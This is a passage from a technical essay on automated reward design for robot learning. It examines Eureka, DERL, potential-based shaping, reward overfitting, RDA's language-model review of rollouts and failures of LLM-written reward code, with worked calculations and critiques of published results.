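The sign of the correlation does not show that the two rewards favour different behaviour. Adding a shaping term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) does not change which policy is optimal, but it can change the correlation to almost any value if Φ is large enough. A nonlinear relationship between the rewards also lowers the correlation. Suppose one reward is the drawer opening x and another is exp(20·x), with x spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 metres. Both are highest when the drawer is fully open, and both rank all positions in the same order, yet their correlation is only 0.75. Some measures are designed to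 ignore some of these differences, but the Pearson correlation is not.

The correlation also depends on which transitions are used. They come from a policy that was learning to maximise the Eureka reward, so states it avoided have little effect. In the cabinet task, a transition with the drawer wide open can have a thousand times the reward of one with the drawer shut. The correlation then depends mostly on whether the human reward was above or below its average in those few transitions. The correlation of −0.30 may have arisen because the robot opened the drawer with a grip or movement that the human reward penalised.

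For the Shadow hand, the quaternion error alone does not explain the negative sign. If positive and negative d are equally common at every angle, the rotation reward averages 1.32 at the target, 1.03 at 120 degrees and 1.00 at 180 degrees, so it decreases as the angle grows, like the human reward's orientation term. The negative sign must come from an imbalance between positive and negative d or from the other terms. It plausibly comes from how dropped blocks are treated, since the human reward subtracts 10 points for every metre between the block and its target position.

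The cabinet reward may well contain a design principle, which is to reward progress on the task far more than preparation for it. The Shadow hand reward is weaker evidence that automatic design discovers such principles, because its unusual features look like two programming mistakes that did not prevent learning. Retraining with the two lines corrected would show whether the mistakes helped, hurt or made no difference.

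### Weights, names and comments

Readers usually judge a term's importance by the number in front of it, which can mislead them because the rest of the term's formula can cancel that number's effect. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from the human reward, which subtracts D, the summed distance of a hand's five fingertips from the handle it should hold. Eureka's first revision subtracts 3·(1 − exp(−0.1·D)) for the right hand. The weight has risen from 1 to 3, but for small D the expression is close to 0.3·D, so finger distance matters less than a third as much as before. For the left hand, which has a weight of 2, it matters about a fifth as much.

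The human reward for this task also has a misleading term. When D is below 0.7 metres for both hands, the reward adds 0.5 − 2·s, where s is the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle. This term, also named "up_rew", is supposed to reward bringing the two together. But it is negative when s is more than 25 centimetres, so the robot then loses reward by taking hold of both handles. In the recorded training run, the average D for the right hand fell to about 0.4 metres, while the left hand's stayed at around 0.85. We would expect this if the robot had learned to keep one hand away, though averages cannot prove that it did. Eureka's revision replaced the term with 5·(1 − 2·s), which stays positive up to 50 centimetres, and the success rate rose from 11% to 91%.

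Both versions use the same fingertip positions, handles and spout. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them. Human readers may likewise be less skilled at judging how they are combined. The quantities in a reward are easy to identify, but in the kettle task the constants and the shapes of the formulas made the difference between failure and success.

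Exponentials can also make a term saturate, which means that it barely responds to changes in its input. The Shadow hand reward exp(−10·(1 − d)) falls to 0.05 when the block is 90 degrees from the target and to 0.007 at 120 degrees. Beyond that, turning the block 20 degrees closer makes almost no difference to the reward. The name "rotation_reward" and its comment are accurate, but the term provides hardly any guidance over much of its range.

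Eureka's next edit to that reward added an "angular velocity penalty", which, according to the language model's explanation, would penalise large angular velocities and make the spinning more stable. For an angular speed w above 5, the penalty is exp(−10·(w − 5)). It falls from 1 just above the threshold to 0.37 at 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5, so a fast-spinning block incurs almost no penalty. The average number of targets reached still rose, from 9.3 to 10.4. The same code contains a constant named "rotation_temp", set to 20 and described in a comment as the scaling factor for the rotation reward. The prompt had called for a named constant, but the formula uses a hard-coded 20 instead, so editing the constant would change nothing.

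The statistics accompanying the code may not reveal such problems. In the first round of this search, the average rotation reward was 0.31 at the second checkpoint and 0.32 at the last, while the number of targets reached in a row grew from 0.8 to 8.8. The reward probably stayed flat because each success brings a new target, which makes the reward low again. Someone who looked only at the rotation reward would have concluded that the robot had stopped learning.

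The humanoid reward in which a person spotted the missing torso penalty has comments that are plainly wrong. One term is labelled a "penalty for jumping", supposedly for having both feet off the ground, but it counts how often entries 54 and 55 of the robot's observation are zero. The observation code in the same paper puts the forces at two joints in those entries, and the force sensors do not begin until entry 75. The term also adds up the count over all the robots simulated in parallel, so every robot receives the same penalty. Another term is supposed to reward alternating leg movements, but it uses the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, which a robot can maximise by holding the joints apart without moving. A third, described as a penalty for using the legs unequally, is smallest when the two positions add up to 1, so unequal positions of 1 and 0 receive the smallest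 penalty.

The person who commented on this code noticed that a term had disappeared but did not mention that other terms failed to measure what their comments described. A reader can spot the missing term by looking at the names, but finding the other errors requires counting through an observation of 108 numbers. Most viewers still preferred the robot trained with this code, perhaps because the posture terms were correct.

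### Bounded and unbounded rewards

One remedy is to restrict the language the search can use. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, describe DERL, a search whose rewards are short arithmetic expressions. They tested it on language models that act in text-based environments or solve mathematics problems, not on robots. A small language model writes each expression by combining a few prewritten measures with numbers and arithmetic operators, and training makes it more likely to propose expressions that work. The text environments use four measures: g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ score its steps in the first, middle and last third of an attempt.

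Cheng and colleagues sort the proposed rewards into three classes. Stable rewards are weighted sums, such as 0.5·g₁ + 0.8·g₂, or expressions with a division that limits the result, such as g₁/(g₂ + 1). Unstable rewards are mostly products with nothing to limit them, such as g₁·(g₂ + 0.2)·g₃. If one factor is close to zero, the whole reward vanishes whatever the other factors are. Cheng and colleagues call this a veto. Invalid rewards penalise something desirable, for instance by putting a minus sign in front of the whole expression. In a run of nine rounds with eight proposals each, stable rewards became dominant and unstable ones declined sharply, although nobody had told the model to prefer either.

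The classes describe how smoothly training is likely to run, but they are a poor guide to whether a person will understand the reward. The cabinet reward is a plain sum, but one of its terms can be a thousand times larger than the others. The Shadow hand reward is hard to interpret even though neither factor in its product can come near zero and the total always lies between about −0.1 and 1.65. Even the example of an unbounded product is bounded in practice. It cannot exceed 1.2, because g₁, g₂ and g₃ all lie between 0 and 1, but its weakness is that one factor near zero can cancel the rest of the product.

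Cheng and colleagues consider their expressions auditable because they are short and use interpretable measures, and recommend inspecting them before deployment. Some of the results support this. Three of the listed programs ran without errors but produced agents that completed 1% of validation tasks or fewer. In all three, the number multiplying g₁ can never be positive, so the agent is never rewarded for completing the task. A reader who knows school algebra could have rejected these programs without training any agents.

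The same kind of reading would also have rejected one of the best programs. It is printed as

g₁ + 2·(g₂ + 3·(g₃ − 2))·0.1 + 4·0.3 − 5·(g₄ + 1)

and simplifies to g₁ + 0.2·g₂ + 0.6·g₃ − 5·g₄ − 5. Its largest weight is a penalty for good steps in the last third of the attempt, five times the reward for completing the task. An agent that succeeds with perfect step scores earns −8.2, and one that fails with step scores of zero earns −5. Yet the agent trained on this reward completed 89.8% of the validation tasks, level with the best result among the programs listed for the first four rounds. The training method may explain this. It compares several attempts at the same task and uses only the differences between their rewards. If the agent first learns to make g₄ zero in every attempt, that term no longer distinguishes them, and completing the task becomes the main way to earn more.

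The 89.8% does not prove that this reward is better than an ordinary one. The other program with that result, g₁ + g₂·g₃/2 − g₄/3, had scored 85.9% two rounds earlier, so differences of a few points may be chance. Still, both programs produced successful agents despite giving a desirable measure a negative weight.

An audit also has to cover the measures themselves. In an experiment on mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues secretly reversed a measure that checked for correct answer formatting, so that it returned −1 for a well-formatted answer. The trained model learned to give this measure a negative weight, which restored the reward for good formatting. Final accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 79.2% for the unaltered measures. A reader who saw only the expression and the measure's name would have concluded that the reward discouraged correct formatting.

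## Why does a search settle on rewards that do not state the goal?

Programming mistakes explain some of the odd rewards that searches have kept. But even an error-free search of every possible reward would often select one that does not state the goal, because the reward from which a robot learns a task best may not be the best description of that task.

### The best reward for a limited learner

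Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a formal basis by comparing reward design to evolution. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but an animal's brain rewards it for eating or exploring long before any offspring appear. In their framework, a learner A can use any reward r from a set R. It spends a lifetime in an environment E, drawn at random from a distribution P, which produces a history h, the record of everything it observed and did. A fitness function F gives each history a score. The optimal reward r* is the one with the highest expected fitness:

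r* = argmax 𝔼[F(h)] over all r in R, with E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for learner A using reward r in environment E. Ma and colleagues based Eureka's definition of reward design on this one, but their F scores a policy. The F here scores the learner's whole lifetime, including the time spent learning.

The formula uses F only to evaluate the outcome, so r* does not have to resemble F. A designer could reward fitness directly by giving a point whenever it goes up. If R contains that reward, r* does at least as well, and it does better if another reward in R leads the learner to higher fitness.

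The best reward also depends on the learner. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis, Sorg and colleagues explain that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for a learner with ample time, an unchanging environment and an algorithm certain to find the best policy. Real learners fall short of these conditions, and a major function of the best reward is to make up for their limits.

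### An agent that needs food and water

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world of 36 squares, with walls that form four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. These locations stay fixed during an agent's life but differ between lives. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating satisfies its hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step.

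The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so it consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 sets of these numbers over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many sets led to higher fitness than any reward that ignored thirst.

| State of the agent | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
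|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The fitness function contains no preference for hungry agents to avoid thirst or for fed agents to seek it, although someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the designer wanted both.

The 0.04-point difference between the two hungry states gives the agent an immediate benefit from drinking. Without it, the agent would have to discover that a drink helps it to eat many steps later, after a walk across the grid. Fitness peaked when the difference was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value led to higher fitness than a reward that ignored thirst. Some other rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that agents drank a lot and ate too rarely.

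The negative values for hunger help by encouraging exploration, though this is not apparent from the reward alone. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. All the estimates start within 0.001 of zero. When hungry steps give a small negative reward, the estimate for an action falls below zero once the agent has tried it, so untried actions have higher estimates and the agent tries those next. Singh and colleagues suggest that the plainest reward, a positive number for a meal and zero otherwise, did very poorly because it lacks this effect. If the estimates had started far below zero, the same reward of −0.05 would not have encouraged exploration.

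The higher reward of 1.0 for agents that are both fed and thirsty serves no purpose, because it gives the agent no reason to act differently. An agent is fed only just after a meal, and it cannot eat while thirsty, so it can be both only if thirst returns on the step of the meal, which happens one time in ten whatever the agent does. A meal is therefore worth 0.9·0.5 + 0.1·1.0 = 0.55 points on average, and replacing both rewards with 0.55 would leave every policy's expected return the same.

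An experiment in the longer article produced a reward even further from the goal. An agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. After it eats one, a new worm appears out of sight at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it ignores which corridors it has already checked. With a reward of one point per worm, the agent got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate about 61. With the best reward found, the planning agent ate 409. That reward gave eating a weight of only 0.147, compared with 0.989 for actions the agent had not taken recently in the same situation. Fitness counted only worms eaten, but a reader judging by the weights would think the task was exploration.

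These are tiny environments with simple learners, and a robot hand differs from them in most respects. But reward searches for robots also use a fixed amount of training and an algorithm that may not find the best policy, so the best reward can differ from the goal there too.

### Different rewards with the same goal

Some rewards look odd but favour exactly the behaviour the designer wants. This is true of rewards with the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, where they call Φ a potential. For an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the shaping terms is

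[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first part is zero if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In an episode that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as long as Φ is bounded. The return with shaping is then the original return minus Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

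Since Φ can be any function, every reward has infinitely many variants with the same best policy. Suppose a robot has to slide a block along a table, and Φ is ten times the block's height in metres. The code would appear to reward lifting the block, at about 10 points a metre, but the robot would gain nothing overall from lifting it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. Some tools for comparing rewards first convert each reward to a standard form, which removes such differences.

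Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### A bonus for standing by a door

A simple bonus can do this. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a goal behind a door, and the designer adds 0.1 points for every step it spends near the door, hoping to draw it there. With γ at 0.99, a robot that stands by the door for 100 steps collects

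0.1·(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = 0.1·(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 6.3

which is more than six times the reward for the goal. Standing there for 11 steps is already worth more than 1 point.

A potential of 10 near the door and 0 elsewhere would also draw the robot there. The robot gains 0.99·10 = 9.9 points for arriving, loses 0.1 points for every further step by the door, and loses 10 for leaving. The discounted total is zero however long it waits before leaving. This safe version has much larger terms than the harmful one, so a reader who judged by size would mistake the safe version for the harmful one.

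Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe similar failures. A program rewarded for balancing a bicycle may ride in circles if turning towards the destination is risky, and a robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball may do that instead of scoring.

Reward searches are not normally limited to potentials. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, mention one exception, a search by Elfwing and colleagues that evolved the weights of a potential-based term. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, point out that the language-model rewards in their study are not potential-based and so carry no guarantee. They warn that a bonus repeated at every step can favour delay, which they also observed in practice, and that even a one-time bonus can change which route is best. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study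 of a running humanoid, most successful robot rewards also lack the guarantee.

Restricting a search to potentials would help readers, who could then ignore the shaping term when working out what the reward favours. But a potential can slow learning as well as speed it up, as *Reward shaping*, an online tutorial, notes. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a potential's usefulness depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. Preserving the best policy is also of little use to a learner that cannot reach it. Singh and colleagues explain that no potential could have helped the worm-eating agent, because its planning favoured the policy that got stuck. The agent needed a reward that permanently changed its behaviour.

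### Rewards fitted to one learner

A reward that makes up for one learner's limits may suit another learner badly. Booth, Knox and colleagues call this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). A reward is overfitted if it beats some alternative under the conditions in which the designer chose it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

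To measure it, Booth and colleagues used a version of the food-and-water world with episodes of 200 steps. They scored each reward by the total number of steps the agent spent without hunger during training. Each reward had four values, each chosen from a list of nine. After removing rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, they had 5,196 left. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each, then changed one setting and repeated the process.

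They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means any two rewards kept their order about 54% of the time, hardly more often than by chance. This is partly because γ affects the task as well as the learner. A meal ten steps away keeps 90% of its value when γ is 0.99 but only 11% when it is 0.8. The learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates, does not affect the task, yet changing it from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a tau of only 0.11. Chance differences between runs must also have lowered both tau values somewhat.

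Booth and colleagues then compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 rewards written by people. The highest tau was 0.25, between PPO and A2C, and four of the six pairs had values just below zero. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. They singled it out because the gap was large, so luck probably exaggerated it. In 30 further runs, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

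For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards in this experiment stated the goal directly, giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. An indirect reward is therefore not always better, even in a world where it greatly helped Q-learning.

The study covers a single small task, but its findings are relevant to searched rewards because a search normally tests its candidates with one algorithm. Eureka, for example, uses only PPO. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm, and give this as one reason for showing the language model how each term changed during training. This feedback may improve the rewards for PPO, but it also fits them more closely to PPO. Wang and colleagues also used PPO throughout, and they state that they do not claim their rewards are valid for other algorithms.

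### How experts weigh the terms

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water task. Almost all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain goal. The best policy under the participant's reward did the task properly for 83% of participants when food and water were in adjacent corners, and for 47% when they were in opposite corners.

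Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is strict because a better result with just one algorithm counts as overfitting.

The main cause of invalid rewards was that participants ranked the states from best to worst and gave them matching numbers. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. An agent that stays at the water can then collect up to 0.3 points a step, a discounted total of about 30 with a discount factor γ of 0.99, and its best policy is to keep drinking forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. People who read reward code may well judge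 each number the same way, by its sign and size, without asking how often the robot can collect it.

In the kettle task, Eureka turned a failing human reward into a successful one using the same quantities, which also suggests that people have more trouble combining quantities than choosing them. Ma and colleagues reason that choosing them takes mostly common sense, while combining them takes specialised experience. In the food-and-water study, the quantities were already chosen and participants only had to set four numbers, but about half still got them wrong.

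### Does an odd reward matter if the fitness function is right?

A defender of reward search could reply that nobody needs to understand the reward, because the robot runs the policy and not the reward. If the fitness function measures what the designer wants and the policy scores well, the reward has worked. The worm-eating agent supports this reply, since its designers wanted it to eat worms and a reward mostly for exploration made it eat hundreds of times more of them.

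Fitness functions usually measure only part of what a designer cares about. In Eureka's two-handed tasks, fitness is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two policies with the same success rate can differ in how hard they grip or how fast they move, and the reward affects those differences. An odd term that doesn't lower the success rate can therefore remain in the reward that the search selects and change how the robot does the task. The fitness function can also be wrong, particularly if a language model wrote both it and the reward.

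A fitness score also covers only the conditions tested. One participant's reward function gave the agent −0.05 per step when it was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. The policy that maximizes this reward does the task when food and water are in adjacent corners, but stays at the water and remains hungry when they are in opposite corners. A search that tested only adjacent corners would not reveal this flaw, but a reader might find it by adding up the 0.5 points per step.

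How well a reward works also depends on the length of training. Ma and colleagues scored each training run on a final reward by the best of ten checkpoints, so a reward can score well even if the policy gets worse later in training. A team that reuses such a reward and trains for longer may end up with a worse policy. Anyone who saves a reward found by search should therefore record the algorithm, settings and length of training used with it, and test it again if any of them changes.

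## Do robots trained on searched rewards do what was asked?

A robot can complete a task while ignoring instructions about how to do it, and a fitness function that only tests for completion will miss this. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) measured completion separately from how the robot did the task. They built a reward search called the Reward Design Agent (RDA) and compared it with Eureka and with human-written rewards on 16 simulated tasks, 12 from ManiSkill (tabletop tasks for a robot arm) and four from HumanoidBench (tasks for a humanoid).

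In one humanoid task, the instruction is to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a destination. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward got the package there in 95% of attempts, but it threw the package instead of pushing it. The success test ends the episode once the package is within 10 centimetres of the destination horizontally, regardless of its height or speed, so a package flying over the destination would count as delivered.

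Lee and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how the humanoid behaved when trained with the human-written reward. In a caption, they write that it delivered the package by kicking or throwing it, but in the text they write that it reached the box and failed to deliver it. They list a success rate of zero in the results.

### Reviewing the robot's movements

RDA adds a review of the trained robot's movements before each new round of code. GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text, reviews the movements and writes the code. It receives the instruction, a picture of the scene and code describing the environment, and divides the task into subtasks. The package task has seven, from standing upright to stopping the box within 10 centimetres of its destination. GPT-5 then writes four candidate rewards for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid task. Each candidate is a weighted sum of terms,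 most of which correspond to subtasks.

RDA trains a policy on every candidate reward function and records three rollouts of each. GPT-5 then reviews the rollouts, using prompts that Lee and colleagues published. It receives frames from a rollout and the values of the reward terms at the same steps, describes what the robot did in each subtask, and gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. Its prompt includes an instruction to watch for unintended strategies, such as crawling. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score, whereas Eureka keeps the one with the highest fitness. GPT-5 may then reword one subtask before it revises the winning reward. The loop runs five times, which takes 240 to 360 GPU-hours for a humanoid task.

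In one early rollout of the package task, the humanoid pushed the box by crouching and leaning its upper body against it. GPT-5 scored the hand placement 0.5 and reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face of the box, in continuous contact. In the next reward, it multiplied the terms for forward motion and progress by the placement score of the worse-placed hand, so a humanoid that pushes with its upper body earns little from either term.

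The success rate on this task reached 100% within the first two rounds, when instruction alignment was only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alignment later rose to 0.68, but a search guided by success rate could not have ranked the later rewards above the earlier ones.

Ma and colleagues had a person review the behavior of a humanoid being trained to run. The humanoid moved by squat jumps until the person described the fault.

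### Success and alignment on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues took success rates from the benchmarks' own tests and had GPT-4.1, an older model, rate alignment. It scored five videos of each policy, four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the robot had performed all actions and goals as intended. The table shows the averages, rescaled from 0 to 1. The human-written rewards are the shaped ones that come with the benchmarks. Eureka used the same language model, instructions and computing budget as RDA. Lee and colleagues ran each task three times with different random seeds.

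| Task | Success, human | Success, Eureka | Success, RDA | Alignment, human | Alignment, Eureka | Alignment, RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pull a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poke a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lift a peg upright | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
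| Place a sphere | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stack cubes | 99% | 100% | 67% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Insert a peg | 15% | 99% | 67% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 83% | 70% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Roll a ball | 37% | 97% | 95% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pull a cube with a tool | 64% | 75% | 84% | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Plug in a charger | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
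| **Tabletop average** | 74% | 87% | 90% | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid: push an object | 20% | 80% | 67% | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid: deliver a package | 0% | 95% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Humanoid: go through a door | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid: basketball | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Humanoid average** | 5% | 52% | 42% | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Both searches usually produced robots that did the tabletop tasks as instructed, even though nobody looked at Eureka's robots during its search. RDA's lead in alignment on these tasks comes from two of them, lifting a peg and plugging in a charger. On the other ten, Eureka's average is slightly higher, at 0.96 against 0.94. Lifting the peg is the only tabletop task on which a robot that always succeeded scored below 0.5 for alignment.

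On the humanoid tasks, which are longer, RDA has the higher alignment but Eureka has the higher success rate. The human-written rewards did badly on both measures, but the alignment comparison is not quite fair to them. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions after the benchmark's designers had written their rewards. In the paper's text, the human-written rewards average 0.25 for alignment and 8% for success on these tasks, which is higher than the per-task results imply.

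### How far the alignment scores can support the comparison

RDA's basketball robots received the highest possible alignment score without ever passing the success test. Under GPT-4.1's instructions, a robot that misses the basket should not get 5 points. Lee and colleagues observed that rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it at the basket, so the success test is probably right and the ratings wrong. Excluding basketball cuts RDA's lead over Eureka in average alignment on the humanoid tasks from 0.23 to 0.14 (0.60 versus 0.46). The charger task has the same problem on a smaller scale, with an alignment score of 1.00 even though a third of RDA's attempts failed.

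The description of the ratings does not fit the published numbers either. Lee and colleagues say they averaged 60 ratings per task and divided by 5. Since the lowest rating is 1, no score could be below 0.2, yet several are zero. Every score also matches a multiple of 1/24 rounded to two decimals, whereas 60 ratings would allow much finer steps. The published scores may therefore be based on fewer ratings than the paper describes.

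Three seeds are few for comparisons like these. RDA has a success rate of 67% on four tasks, which is what two runs that always succeed and one that always fails would produce. A different outcome in one run could change such a result by 33 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also used a model to evaluate rollouts when RDA chose its rewards, and a model to evaluate videos when they measured its alignment. This gives RDA an advantage over Eureka, which never used video, although they tried to limit the bias by using different models for the two jobs.

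Stronger evidence for the review comes from a test in which Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over the charger and package tasks. Eureka alone had an alignment of 0.31, and continuing from the best earlier policy instead of training afresh raised it to 0.35. Adding the review raised alignment to 0.82 and the success rate from 55% to 83%. The increase in alignment is large enough that it would remain even with a good deal of error in the ratings. However, the test does not show how much the images contributed, because GPT-5 also received the values of the reward terms and was explicitly asked to look for unintended behaviour.

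Dividing the task into subtasks then raised alignment only to 0.84, but it raised success from 83% to 100%. The gain in success is doubtful, because RDA's success rates in the main results, 67% on the charger task and 100% on the package task, also average 83%.

### Rewards that prevent success

Some generated rewards produce policies that do not complete the task. Wang and colleagues studied such failures mainly in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, picks up objects and opens doors. These agents have no joints or balance to control, so the results are better evidence about the logic of reward code than about robot movement. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a similar task set along a corridor, and in LavaGap the agent must reach a goal without touching lava.

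| Success rate | No shaping | Generated once | Generated and refined | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the generated rewards, and each figure is an average over ten seeds. On LavaGap, the agent did worse with generated shaping than with the task's own reward alone, even after refinement. Results for rewards generated once also varied widely. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation was 47 percentage points, because some rewards led to almost perfect agents and others to agents that hardly ever reached the goal.

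Wang and colleagues found two common causes of failure. The first, which they call reward flooding, occurs when small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in about 5% of attempts. The second was misunderstanding the interface. The simulator gives each action a number, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, and some reward functions used the wrong numbers. Others read undocumented fields. When Wang and colleagues described every action and field in the prompt, none of the reward functions they evaluated used an undocumented field or an invalid action number.

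For the refined rewards, a program trained an agent for 500 episodes. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the program warned the language model of possible reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The model then revised the reward code up to three times. When the model received the training figures but neither the warnings nor a fixed list of common mistakes to avoid, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%.

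The list might also help a model that receives it before writing its first reward. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the same list and a complete description of the interface to models that wrote a reward only once. Across three language models and two tasks, refinement changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% on DoorKey-8×8 at the first attempt, so refinement could add almost nothing there. Better instructions therefore account for much of the large gains in the table, and the separate effect of diagnosing failures remains uncertain because each comparison used only ten seeds.

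The warnings also went wrong on two simulated running robots, which are closer to real robot control. These tasks have no success test, so the program recorded a success rate of zero beside an average reward of around 2,000 and warned of reward hacking every time. That combination can indicate hacking in other tasks, but here it can occur during normal progress. The language model responded to the warnings by removing useful reward terms. The one-legged Hopper scored 525 with the refined rewards and 882 with the simulator's standard reward, after the same number of training episodes.

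*DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up by some of Eureka's developers, extended the method to physical robots, including four-legged ones. Lee and colleagues credit it with showing that safety instructions in the prompt make the resulting rewards harder to hack. Their own results and those of Wang and colleagues come entirely from simulation, so they do not show whether a robot that follows instructions there would still do so on real hardware.

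### What a reader of the code could have caught

Reward flooding is easy to find by reading the reward function. The first DoorKey-8×8 reward printed by Wang and colleagues gives 0.01 points for each step the agent holds the key and 0.25 for opening the door, so holding the key for 25 steps adds as much reward as opening the door. Readers can also spot a wrong action number if they have the simulator's documentation.

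The first package reward that Lee and colleagues print is harder to interpret. It has twelve terms, which add up to at most 1.10 points a step, excluding the 8-point bonus for success. The position of the hands affects only three terms, which together contribute at most 0.30. The weights show that a humanoid may earn most of the reward, and the whole bonus, without pushing with its hands. But the code permits leaning, kicking and throwing, and only a rollout shows which of these the policy has learned.

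Reading also reveals an error in the term for standing upright. It compares the height of the pelvis with a constant of 1.65 metres, which is plausible for the head of an adult-sized humanoid but far too high for its pelvis. With the pelvis at 1 metre, the term is

0.15·exp(−((1.65 − 1)/0.2)²) ≈ 0.000004

so standing at full height earns practically nothing from it. A separate term for keeping the torso vertical still works. Watching a crouching robot would tell a reviewer that something was wrong with its posture, but not that this constant was at fault.

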